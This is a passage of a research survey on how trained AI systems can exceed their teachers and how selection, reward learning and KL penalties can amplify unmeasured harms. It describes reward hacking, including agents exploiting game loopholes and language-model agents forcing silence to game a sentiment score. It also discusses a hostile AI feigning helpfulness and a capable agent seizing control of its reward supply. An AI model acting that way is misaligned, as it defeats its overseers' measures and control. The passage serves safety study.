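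The bound is exact when the learner still behaves like the teacher and gets looser as they diverge. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the teacher pulls each equally often, it succeeds 75% of the time, and two-thirds of its successes come from the better lever. The fine-tuned learner therefore pulls that lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time, while the bound is 79%. Fine-tuning stops well short of the best strategy, which is to always pull the better lever and succeed 100% of the time, because the bound for that strategy is minus infinity. A learner that never pulls the worse lever gives zero probability to the successful records in which the teacher pulled it.

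To get closer, Qin and Springenberg weight each successful example by how much more likely a recent copy of the learner is to produce it than the original model was, so examples the learner is already more likely to produce count for more and more. With this change, a language model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, which they report as better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) later found a smaller benefit. The weighted method averaged 31.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 30.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in some other settings.

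Using the tighter bound also loses some of the safety of filtering. The filter in the lever example keeps 75% of runs, so a learner that copies those runs exactly makes no action more than 1.33 times as likely as it was for the teacher. A learner that moves all the way to the better lever pulls it twice as often as the teacher did. That is harmless here, but in general a method that comes closer to reinforcement learning moves further from what the teacher did.

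### Picking the best of n

Selection can also happen after training. In best-of-n, a model draws n answers and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if the model draws it at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution. If no two answers have the same score, answer y wins with probability

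F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores lower. With n = 2, the van in the first town squeezes past 75% of the time, passes wide 21% and waits 4%. It saves 8.8 seconds with a factor of 1.5. With n = 16 it squeezes past nearly every time, but the factor is only 2, because the drivers already squeeze past half the time. The factor gets close to n only for actions that are both rare and high-scoring.

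Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. This bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 512. A developer who tracks only the bound will see it grow slowly while the worst-case factor rises from 16 to 512.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests how much damage selection does in practice. The researchers had a small version of Llama 3.2 generate up to 512 answers to each question. They used a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, to pick one, and could then check whether the chosen answer was correct.

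| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | The same with a penalty for unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The reward model judges ordinary answers reasonably well, but it overrates some odd ones, and best-of-n selects these when it has hundreds of answers to choose from. The penalty in the last column comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unusual, and the penalty lowers the answer's score. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model also beat choosing by the reward model alone at n = 512 on all three tests, scoring 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard.

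If we count wrong answers as the hidden loss, they became 1.4 times as common on GSM8K and 1.2 times as common on BIG-Bench Hard as n rose from its best value to 512. The bound would have allowed a factor of 512, but wrong answers were already too common to increase by a large factor. The experiment shows that selection can work against what people want, but we can learn little from it about how much selection would amplify a rare harm.

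According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It often rises to a peak and then falls, and a developer who can measure true quality can stop at the peak. A developer can't do this for hidden loss, because nobody is measuring it.

Drawing n answers every time takes a lot of compute, so developers often train a model on the best answers instead, which is called distillation. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 this way. A model that copies the best answers exactly has the same factor as best-of-n, at most n, and needs only one draw per answer.

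Where the examples come from matters more than whether the training is supervised. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method called RLDG that first trains a specialist for each task by reinforcement learning, then fine-tunes a general robot model on recordings of the specialists. The general model only copies, but the specialists found their movements partly by trial and error, so human demonstrations no longer limit what it might do.

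### Several rounds

After distilling the best answers into a new model, a developer can repeat the process by drawing n answers from that model. *CUA-Master* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers. In each round, the current model attempts tasks, a program keeps the successful runs, and the developers fine-tune on all the runs kept so far. They restart from the same base model each time to avoid drift. This stops copying errors from building up in the weights, but the new runs still come from an already improved model and carry the effects of earlier selection. Keeping the old runs partly offsets this by diluting the new ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning improves the agent further once more rounds stop helping.

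*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that one round has a limited effect because, without failed examples to push it away, a model stays close to the data it learned from until it generates new data. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains agents to use websites, notes that when rounds are repeated, only their number limits how far the model drifts. It also finds that repeated rounds tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. But Russo proves that copying the successes becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, if a developer collects fresh runs after every small update.

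Each round of best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely as it was in the previous round, so after k rounds it is at most nᵏ times as likely as it was originally. Four rounds of best-of-16 give 16⁴ = 65,536. A harm with a probability of one in a million could therefore rise to about 6.6%. We can be slightly more exact. With exact copying and an unchanged score, the formula from Beirami and colleagues implies that four rounds of best-of-16 are the same as a single best-of-65,536. If the harmful answer always gets the highest score, its probability rises as follows:

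| Rounds of best-of-16 | Worst-case factor | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

A fixed pass mark is much safer than a ranking. If the filter keeps every answer that passes a test, a model that imitates the kept answers exactly will always pass, so a second round of filtering removes nothing and the total factor stays at 1/P(selected). Rankings, such as best-of-n or keeping the best tenth of the latest model's answers, raise the standard in each round.

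The true rise may be far smaller than the one in the table. Suppose a rare answer scores higher than a share u of the original model's answers. After selection equivalent to best-of-N, it is about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 65,536, this exceeds 1 only if u is above 0.9998, so only about one in 5,900 of the original model's answers becomes more common. The rest become rarer, and a harmful answer with a middling score almost never appears. If a harm occurs equally often among high- and low-scoring answers, its frequency doesn't change, however many rounds there are.

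Rare harmful answers may also be missing from the new data by chance. With 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, a one-in-a-million answer has only a 15% chance of appearing at all in the first round. If it doesn't appear, the fine-tuned model may keep some tendency towards it from earlier training, but the new data won't reinforce it.

So the danger comes from harms that score extremely well. Few harms do, but the experiments by Yu, Wu and Block suggest that selection picks them out, because an answer that exploits a flaw in the score will tend to rank near the top. A developer also can't estimate a probability of one in a million from a few thousand records, so even one who knows the factor exactly may not know the probability it multiplies.

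### Asking for an exceptional author

A language model has learned from authors of very different ability, and a prompt can suggest how capable the current author is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers telling the model that it is "a good and extremely capable person" with a certain task, and letting it continue. This works like a request for a high score, but the data contain no scores, so the model has to rely on what it has learned about how capable people write.

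The same bound applies if the model predicts perfectly. If one author in 10,000 fits the description, adding the description makes any text at most 10,000 times as likely. Most of the change should be harmless, since able people mostly write better versions of what others write. But the post gives the example of a capable biologist who invents a very useful technology that an average author couldn't have invented, and that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

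*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the fullest case for this approach. It treats a language model as a predictor of observations of the world, such as what a camera will show. Given a prompt, the model predicts what else is probably true if that text exists. For example, one could prompt it with text about a researcher starting a project and have it predict the results a year later. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, partly because prediction is a simple objective, which they think training is more likely to instill than a more complicated one.

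But a prompt can specify only what the predictor observes, not the facts behind it. A text that begins by calling its author good and capable might come from someone who is neither. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about text that another AI system wrote. If a user asks for work that hardly any person could produce, its most likely author may be an AI, and a good predictor will then write what that AI would write. If that AI is hostile and pretends to be helpful, the predictor's text will also be hostile while appearing helpful.

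Suppose AI systems write one in 1,000 of the texts on some subject, and the requested quality is reached by one human text in a million and one AI text in 100. AI systems then wrote 91% of the texts that reach it. If the user requests a lower quality, which one human text in 1,000 and one AI text in 50 reach, the AI share is only 2%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much ability the user asks for. It also depends on how much of the text comes from AI, which was very little when Hubinger and colleagues wrote in January 2023 and is much more now.

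Their main remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author more likely. For instance, it would help if the training data included each text's web address, because a page on a newspaper's own site is better evidence of a human journalist than the newspaper's name at the top of a document. But an address is still only an observation, and someone could have faked it.

Drawing many continuations and keeping the best makes the problem worse. According to the forum post, the model might then imitate the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. The post also argues that the gain may not justify the extra computation, since each further improvement takes many times more samples and a bigger model might do as well. One commenter agreed that the amount of computation matters, but thought the safety lost through heavier selection mattered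 less than whether the training data were safe to begin with.

Another commenter suggested asking only for fairly good research and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's idea of "fairly good" gradually rises. No single request would be extreme enough to suggest that an AI wrote the research. The post's author agreed that this might be better than asking for superhuman work directly, but wasn't very reassured, because small steps could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system.

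## Working out the teacher's goal and optimising it

A learner can also work out what its teacher was trying to achieve and then look for the best way to achieve it. A learner watching a tennis novice repeatedly hit the net can see that the novice is trying to get the ball over it, and so needn't copy the mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning works out the teacher's goal by looking for a reward that explains the teacher's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Most methods assume that the teacher was close to optimal, so they choose a reward that makes even the teacher's mistakes look sensible. To outperform the teacher, a learner needs some evidence about which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

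### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, take that evidence from a ranking. Their method, T-REX, starts with a few attempts at a task, ordered from worst to best. A neural network gives every situation a number, and the sum over an attempt is its predicted score r. The predicted probability that attempt j is better than attempt i is

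P(j better than i) = e^r(j) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

Training adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible. It mostly compares short clips instead of whole attempts, which turns a dozen attempts into thousands of training pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new player to maximise the predicted score, without using the demonstrations again.

The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The teacher, a partly trained program, supplied 12 attempts per game, and the researchers hid the on-screen score from the network.

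| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

These results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. T-REX didn't need a perfect ranking. When the researchers paid crowd workers to compare videos of the attempts, the workers' answers matched the true order only 63% to 88% of the time, yet T-REX still outperformed the teacher in five of the eight games. With novice human players as teachers, it beat the best human attempt in three of five games.

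The Q*bert result is the most relevant to safety. In the game, a snake called Coily chases the player's character around a pyramid. The trained agent found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward also tracked the true score poorly in this game, so the huge score seems to have been partly luck. In Pong, the same kind of error produced an agent that prolonged games instead of winning them.

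### Making bad examples automatically

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) avoids the effort of ranking demonstrations by hand. Its method, D-REX, clones the teacher and then makes the clone act at random for some fraction of the time. The clone should play worse as that fraction rises, so the amount of noise supplies the ranking. The Atari experiments used five noise levels from 2% to 100%, with 20 games recorded at each. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

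D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. On a simulated running robot it scored 973, while the demonstration scored 188. In Q*bert it found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) improves on D-REX by estimating how performance falls as noise increases, and reports results 87.5% better on average over three robotics tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) doubts that more noise always means worse performance in complicated domains. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for optimising a fixed learned reward, since the learner may reach situations the demonstrations never covered.

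Noise may help D-REX learn to avoid harms that nobody mentioned. A clone of the delivery drivers that steers at random half the time will often mount the pavement, so D-REX should learn that pavements are bad. But as Brown, Goo and Niekum explain, the method tends to ignore any feature that is equally common at every noise level. Random steering would also hardly ever produce a harm that takes skill, such as a shortcut through a school playground that needs five correct turns, so D-REX would have no examples of it to learn from.

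The researchers also prove a condition under which the new player must beat its teacher:

J* − J_T > δ + 2e / (1 − γ)

J* is the highest total reward possible and J_T is the teacher's average, both measured by the true reward. The symbol δ measures how far the new player's behaviour is from the ideal, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. So the teacher must be bad enough, and the learned reward accurate enough, for the new player to improve on the teacher.

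If the true reward covers everything that matters, hidden loss is part of the error e. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 200e. An error of 0.5 in a single situation makes that term 100, which equals the total for a player that earns one point per step forever. The guarantee therefore fails if the learned reward omits one serious harm, even in a situation that no teacher ever entered.

### Beating every demonstration on every cost

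A single learned reward can trade one thing away for another. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aim for behaviour that is better than the demonstrations on every listed cost at once. For each cost feature f, such as time taken or distance from a target, they measure how far the learner falls short of beating a demonstration by a margin:

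subdominance = max(0, α × (f(learner) − f(demonstration)) + 1)

The number α sets the size of the margin. If α is 1 and a demonstration took 10 seconds, a learner that takes 8 seconds has a subdominance of zero, one that takes 9.5 seconds has 0.5, and one that takes 12 seconds has 3. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon contribute nothing and nobody has to remove them from the data.

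The algorithm starts with a weight for each cost and computes the best behaviour under those weights. It then finds the demonstrations that this behaviour fails to beat by the margin, raises the weights of the costs responsible, and repeats.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. The researchers scored each movement on six penalties, based on the cursor's distance from the target, its speed and its acceleration, each measured along and across the direct line. The learned movements beat 78% of the test demonstrations on all six penalties. A standard inverse method beat 50% of them, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data. The paper calls its result "78% superhuman", but the figure covers only the six penalties the researchers chose.

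*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* uses subdominance directly as the penalty in reinforcement learning, without first learning a reward. After each attempt, the algorithm finds the costs on which the learner hasn't clearly beaten the demonstrations and adjusts the learner to reduce them. One experiment, balancing a pole on a cart, comes close to a test of hidden loss. The score rewards keeping the pole up. The last column shows how often each method matches or beats a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often a random demonstration does.

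| Method | Score | Rate of beating demonstrations on every cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 116 | 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 70 | 0.19 |
| T-REX | 199 | 0.04 |
| Subdominance | 198 | 2.64 |

T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly, but it slid the cart from side to side far more than in the demonstrations. Judged only by their scores, the last two methods would look equally good.

The subdominance learner had an advantage because it trained on the costs in the last column. A variant that learned its own cost features from people's preferences still reached 2.04, so the protection can sometimes extend to costs that nobody listed. But that protection isn't reliable. Given human demonstrations of a simulated moon landing, this variant scored −487, while the people averaged 173 and the version with listed costs scored 193.

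### What the learned goal leaves out

Suppose drivers leave between one and two metres when they pass a cyclist, and rounds with narrower gaps are quicker. If the company ranks the rounds by time, T-REX may learn that narrower gaps are better and extend the trend down to ten centimetres. Injuries might be equally rare at one metre and at two, so the company can't tell from the drivers' record how fast injuries rise below one metre. Extrapolating lets the learner outperform its teachers, but it also leads the learner to actions outside the teachers' support, where the likelihood ratio is unbounded.

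Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). People care about a set of attributes of the world, but the reward increases with only some of them. If optimisation settles, every attribute that the reward leaves out ends up at its minimum. This happens because attributes compete for limited resources, so as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can give up some of it for more reward. The theorem assumes that such a trade is always possible, which is realistic for the space around a cyclist but not for everything people value.

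*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds that, under some conditions, the result can be catastrophic even when the optimiser's objective includes every attribute people care about. The objective can still give those attributes the wrong relative weights.

### Staying close to an imitator

The usual remedy is to let the learner pursue the reward but charge it for departing from an imitator. Developers have trained many chatbots this way, starting with a model that predicts human text. The learner maximises

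average reward − λ × KL(learner‖imitator)

where λ sets the price of departing. For a single decision, it is a standard result that the best learner multiplies the imitator's probability for each action by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the imitator in the first town is an exact copy of the drivers, the reward is seconds saved, and λ = 5. The van then squeezes past 75.5% of the time, passes wide 20.4% and waits 4.1%. This saves 8.8 seconds per cyclist and keeps hidden loss to at most 1.51 times the drivers'. The van never mounts the pavement, although that would save 12 seconds, because the copy gives that action zero probability, and multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

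Problems arise when the imitator only approximates the drivers. Suppose it mounts the pavement in 1% of encounters and otherwise copies the drivers, who never do. At λ = 0.5, the trained van mounts the pavement 52% of the time. Its KL divergence from the imitator is only 2.1, but its divergence from the drivers is infinite.

This is the failure already described, in which a learner can be close to an imitator without being close to the teacher. Cohen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that this can happen however close the learner and the teacher both are to the imitator.

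### Why a good imitator leaves room for shortcuts

One might hope that a better imitator with more data would close the gap. The main theorem in the paper implies that for an ideal imitator it hardly closes at all. This imitator, ξ, considers every computer program that could have produced the teacher's behaviour. It gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so short programs start out more credible, and it updates the weights as data arrive. Theorem 1 concerns a moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

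KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))] / ln 2

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something:

- K(U) is the length of the reward function. It is short if the function just adds up rewards.
- K(E) is the length of a test for the new event, such as "it is snowing in June".
- K(v × ξ(h)) is the length of a number, the target value times the probability that ξ gave to the history h so far. Adjusting v slightly can make this number simpler.
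- d is a constant for the code that searches through possible plans. It doesn't depend on the event, on when it happens or on how long the agent runs.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's list with a double that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the double starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Because the two behave the same until E, data from before E doesn't change this ratio, however much of it the imitator sees.

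KL divergence depends on the logarithm of probability, so an agent that switches entirely to behaviour with a probability of 2^−1000 adds only about 693 to the divergence, and does so only once. (The published formula is looser and allows 1,443.) Spread over a million tokens, 693 is less than 0.001 per token, so a penalty that looks strict at each step can still allow the switch.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data can help only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. By Proposition 2, the description length of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even log₂(log₂ t) eventually grows faster, and it rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as the number of steps t grows from a million to a trillion. Cohen and colleagues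 compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the limit. A disaster would follow only if training also found that policy and earning nearly the maximum reward were dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of whatever supplies it.

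Replacing KL divergence with a more ordinary distance, such as total variation, would make things worse. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. If the limit is on total variation, the learner adds probability only to the actions that earn the most reward. A van with a limit of 10% would mount the pavement in 10% of encounters, even if its imitator copied the drivers exactly.

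### The silent schoolteacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They had it write 256-token conversations between a schoolteacher and a pupil. A reinforcement learning agent chose the schoolteacher's words, and the original Mixtral wrote the pupil's replies. A second program rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward.

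The original Mixtral also served as the imitator. Instead of penalising the agent for departing from it, the researchers set a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the two over the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). They built this limit into the agent's design so that the agent couldn't exceed it. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

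The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Because empty lines are short, many fit in a conversation, and the agents switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Nearly all the nats they used went to the first few lines. Once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more nats. The agents with 10 nats used most of their budget in the same way but couldn't force silence as reliably.

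An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, the behaviour can be as rare as once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a schoolteacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agents were probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

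In comparisons of paired conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the agents were silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

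The harm here was mild, and the experiment used one model and one artificial task. It confirms that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't test whether the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it was rewarded.

### Neural networks are not ideal Bayesians

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, since no computer could run it. But both it and a language model are designed to make KL(teacher‖imitator) small, and this direction of KL hardly penalises an imitator for allowing something the teacher never does. Neural networks may also share the ideal imitator's preference for simple explanations, though this is argued by analogy, not proved. With neural networks, however, there is no guarantee that every program keeps its proper share of weight.

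In robotics, networks can have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones that predict an average action and a spread around it. In situations far from the demonstrations, the spread shrank almost to zero, so the clones were most certain where they had the least data. An ideal Bayesian would predict a wide spread there.

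The KL penalty for choosing a different action grows with the inverse square of the spread, so a spread ten times narrower makes the penalty a hundred times larger. The learner then has to follow the clone's guess closely in the situations where the guess is worst, and training becomes slow and unstable. Following the guess closely leaves less room for shortcuts, but it isn't safe either, because the guess may be an action the teacher would never take.

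Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the data, and the learners did much better. So developers have a practical reason to make imitators less certain in new situations. But this also makes them more like the Bayesian imitator in Theorem 1, whose high uncertainty makes shortcuts possible.

### Small divergence, large loss

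A small KL divergence from an imitator doesn't reliably limit harm, even if the imitator is an exact copy of a trusted teacher. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, a learner can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays arbitrarily close to zero.

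Suppose the chance that the imitator's reward exceeds t is 1/t², for any t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above a million occur with probability one in a trillion. A learner that raises this probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average reward, but its KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.0017 nats. If the tail were light, with a chance of e^−t of exceeding t, adding 100 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 95 nats.

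Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If only the error has a heavy tail, a learner can get a very high reward from errors alone while its true quality is no better than the imitator's. If both have light tails and are independent, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. The same two results hold, under slightly stronger conditions, when one keeps only the outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold, as in the filtering methods of the previous section.

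Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models for language and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text with an unusually high reward and found some, but the imitator was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that text 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from the imitator and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Future reward models could be different, and they suggest capping the reward as a precaution.

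The same calculation applies if we replace reward with hidden loss, meaning damage that nobody measures. If the damage from a teacher's rare accidents has a heavy tail, a learner can multiply the expected damage while its KL divergence from the teacher stays near zero. But training pushes towards extreme reward, not extreme damage, so this is mainly a danger where the same behaviour produces both. Capping the reward wouldn't cap the damage, and we can't check the tail of the loss without measuring it.

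### Assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference becomes the cautious imitator already described, which asks for help when its credible models of the teacher disagree. If the true model is among the credible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the teacher does. A learner's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the teacher, so limiting the first also limits the second.

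Sometimes no action fits within the limit, and the learner has to ask a person. Other researchers also rely on asking. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), for example, the learner assumes that what a mentor calls safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal, because nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator for large models. They expect the limit to reduce the learner's ability somewhat, and hope for "decently superhuman" performance without catastrophes.

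An earlier design applies the same caution to the world instead of the teacher. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that receives rewards and has many candidate models of the world. It gathers the most credible models until they together hold a share β of its belief, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

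Such an agent would never try anything new on its own, so it has a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, weighted by credibility, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero.

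Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened and that the agent's class of models is rich enough to recognise. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action that does it. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The number c is the weight, relative to the true model, of an imagined world that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can count against the imagined world. If β is close enough to 1, that world stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

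The same construction undermined the KL penalty. The imitator couldn't rule out that the teacher would change after an unprecedented event, and a reward-seeking learner exploited that doubt. In this case, the agent holds back because it can't rule out that the world would change. Nobody has to describe E in advance, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β above 99.9999%. The true world-model must also be on the list, and no computer could run the agent except with very simple models.

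The agent can still surpass its mentor. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, choosing heads earns 1 and choosing tails earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 on average. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The same example also exposes a gap in the protection. Cohen and Hutter imagine an observer who watches the choices and may become 99% certain that they favour heads. This has only a small probability of happening with the mentor alone, but it is certain to happen with the agent. That doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which exempts events that the mentor's own choice sets off. For a sufficiently pessimistic agent, the two results together imply that the mentor almost always makes the final, innocent choice of heads that convinces the observer, after the agent has supplied most of the evidence.

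The protection is therefore much stronger against new kinds of action than against familiar ones that become more frequent. A pessimistic van would probably never mount the pavement if its drivers never had. But the drivers in the first town already squeeze past half the cyclists they meet, so the van could squeeze past all of them and injure twice as many.

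## Learners that know more than their teacher

A learner can also exceed its teacher because it already knows more about the task. Suppose a fluent French speaker has to work out the instructions for an exercise from a beginner's answers. The answers are full of mistakes, but the speaker soon sees that the task is to put verbs into the past tense, and does it correctly because they already know how.

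A pre-trained language model can be in the same position when it trains on a weaker model's answers. It has often nearly learned the correct rule already, so a small change to the network is enough to fit that rule. The teacher's mistakes usually don't match anything the model has learned, so fitting them takes many more changes. If training stops early, or if the model's structure can't represent the mistakes, the model doesn't learn them. Voting only works when errors vary, but a pre-trained model can avoid copying even a mistake the teacher makes every time, as long as that mistake is hard for it to fit.

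### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because they wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They let a small model play the part of the people. First they fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the learner recovers:

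gap recovered = (learner − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the learner gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the learner has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
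| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest learners |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and learner were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The learners beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but they also copied some of their mistakes. If a teacher is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a perfect learner agrees with it 70% of the time, so any higher agreement means the learner has copied errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the teacher's accuracy. When the learner was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Larger learners had more capacity to copy the teacher's errors, but they copied fewer of them than smaller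 learners did.

The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the learner for being confident in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest learner, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Because of the added term, the learner is no longer purely copying the teacher.

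Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in the analogy. The large models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. So although the learner beat the model that labelled its examples, it may not have beaten everyone it had learned from. A model better than all people would have no such text to draw on.

Later theory mostly supports the idea that learners exceed their teachers because of what they already know. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove in simple models that a learner can outperform its teacher in three ways. It can smooth out the errors of a teacher that fitted its own data too closely, it can have a structure better suited to the target, or it can learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and supply the hard ones from pre-training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*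 (2026) also derives the effect, but it assumes the learner already knows the relevant features and doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from.

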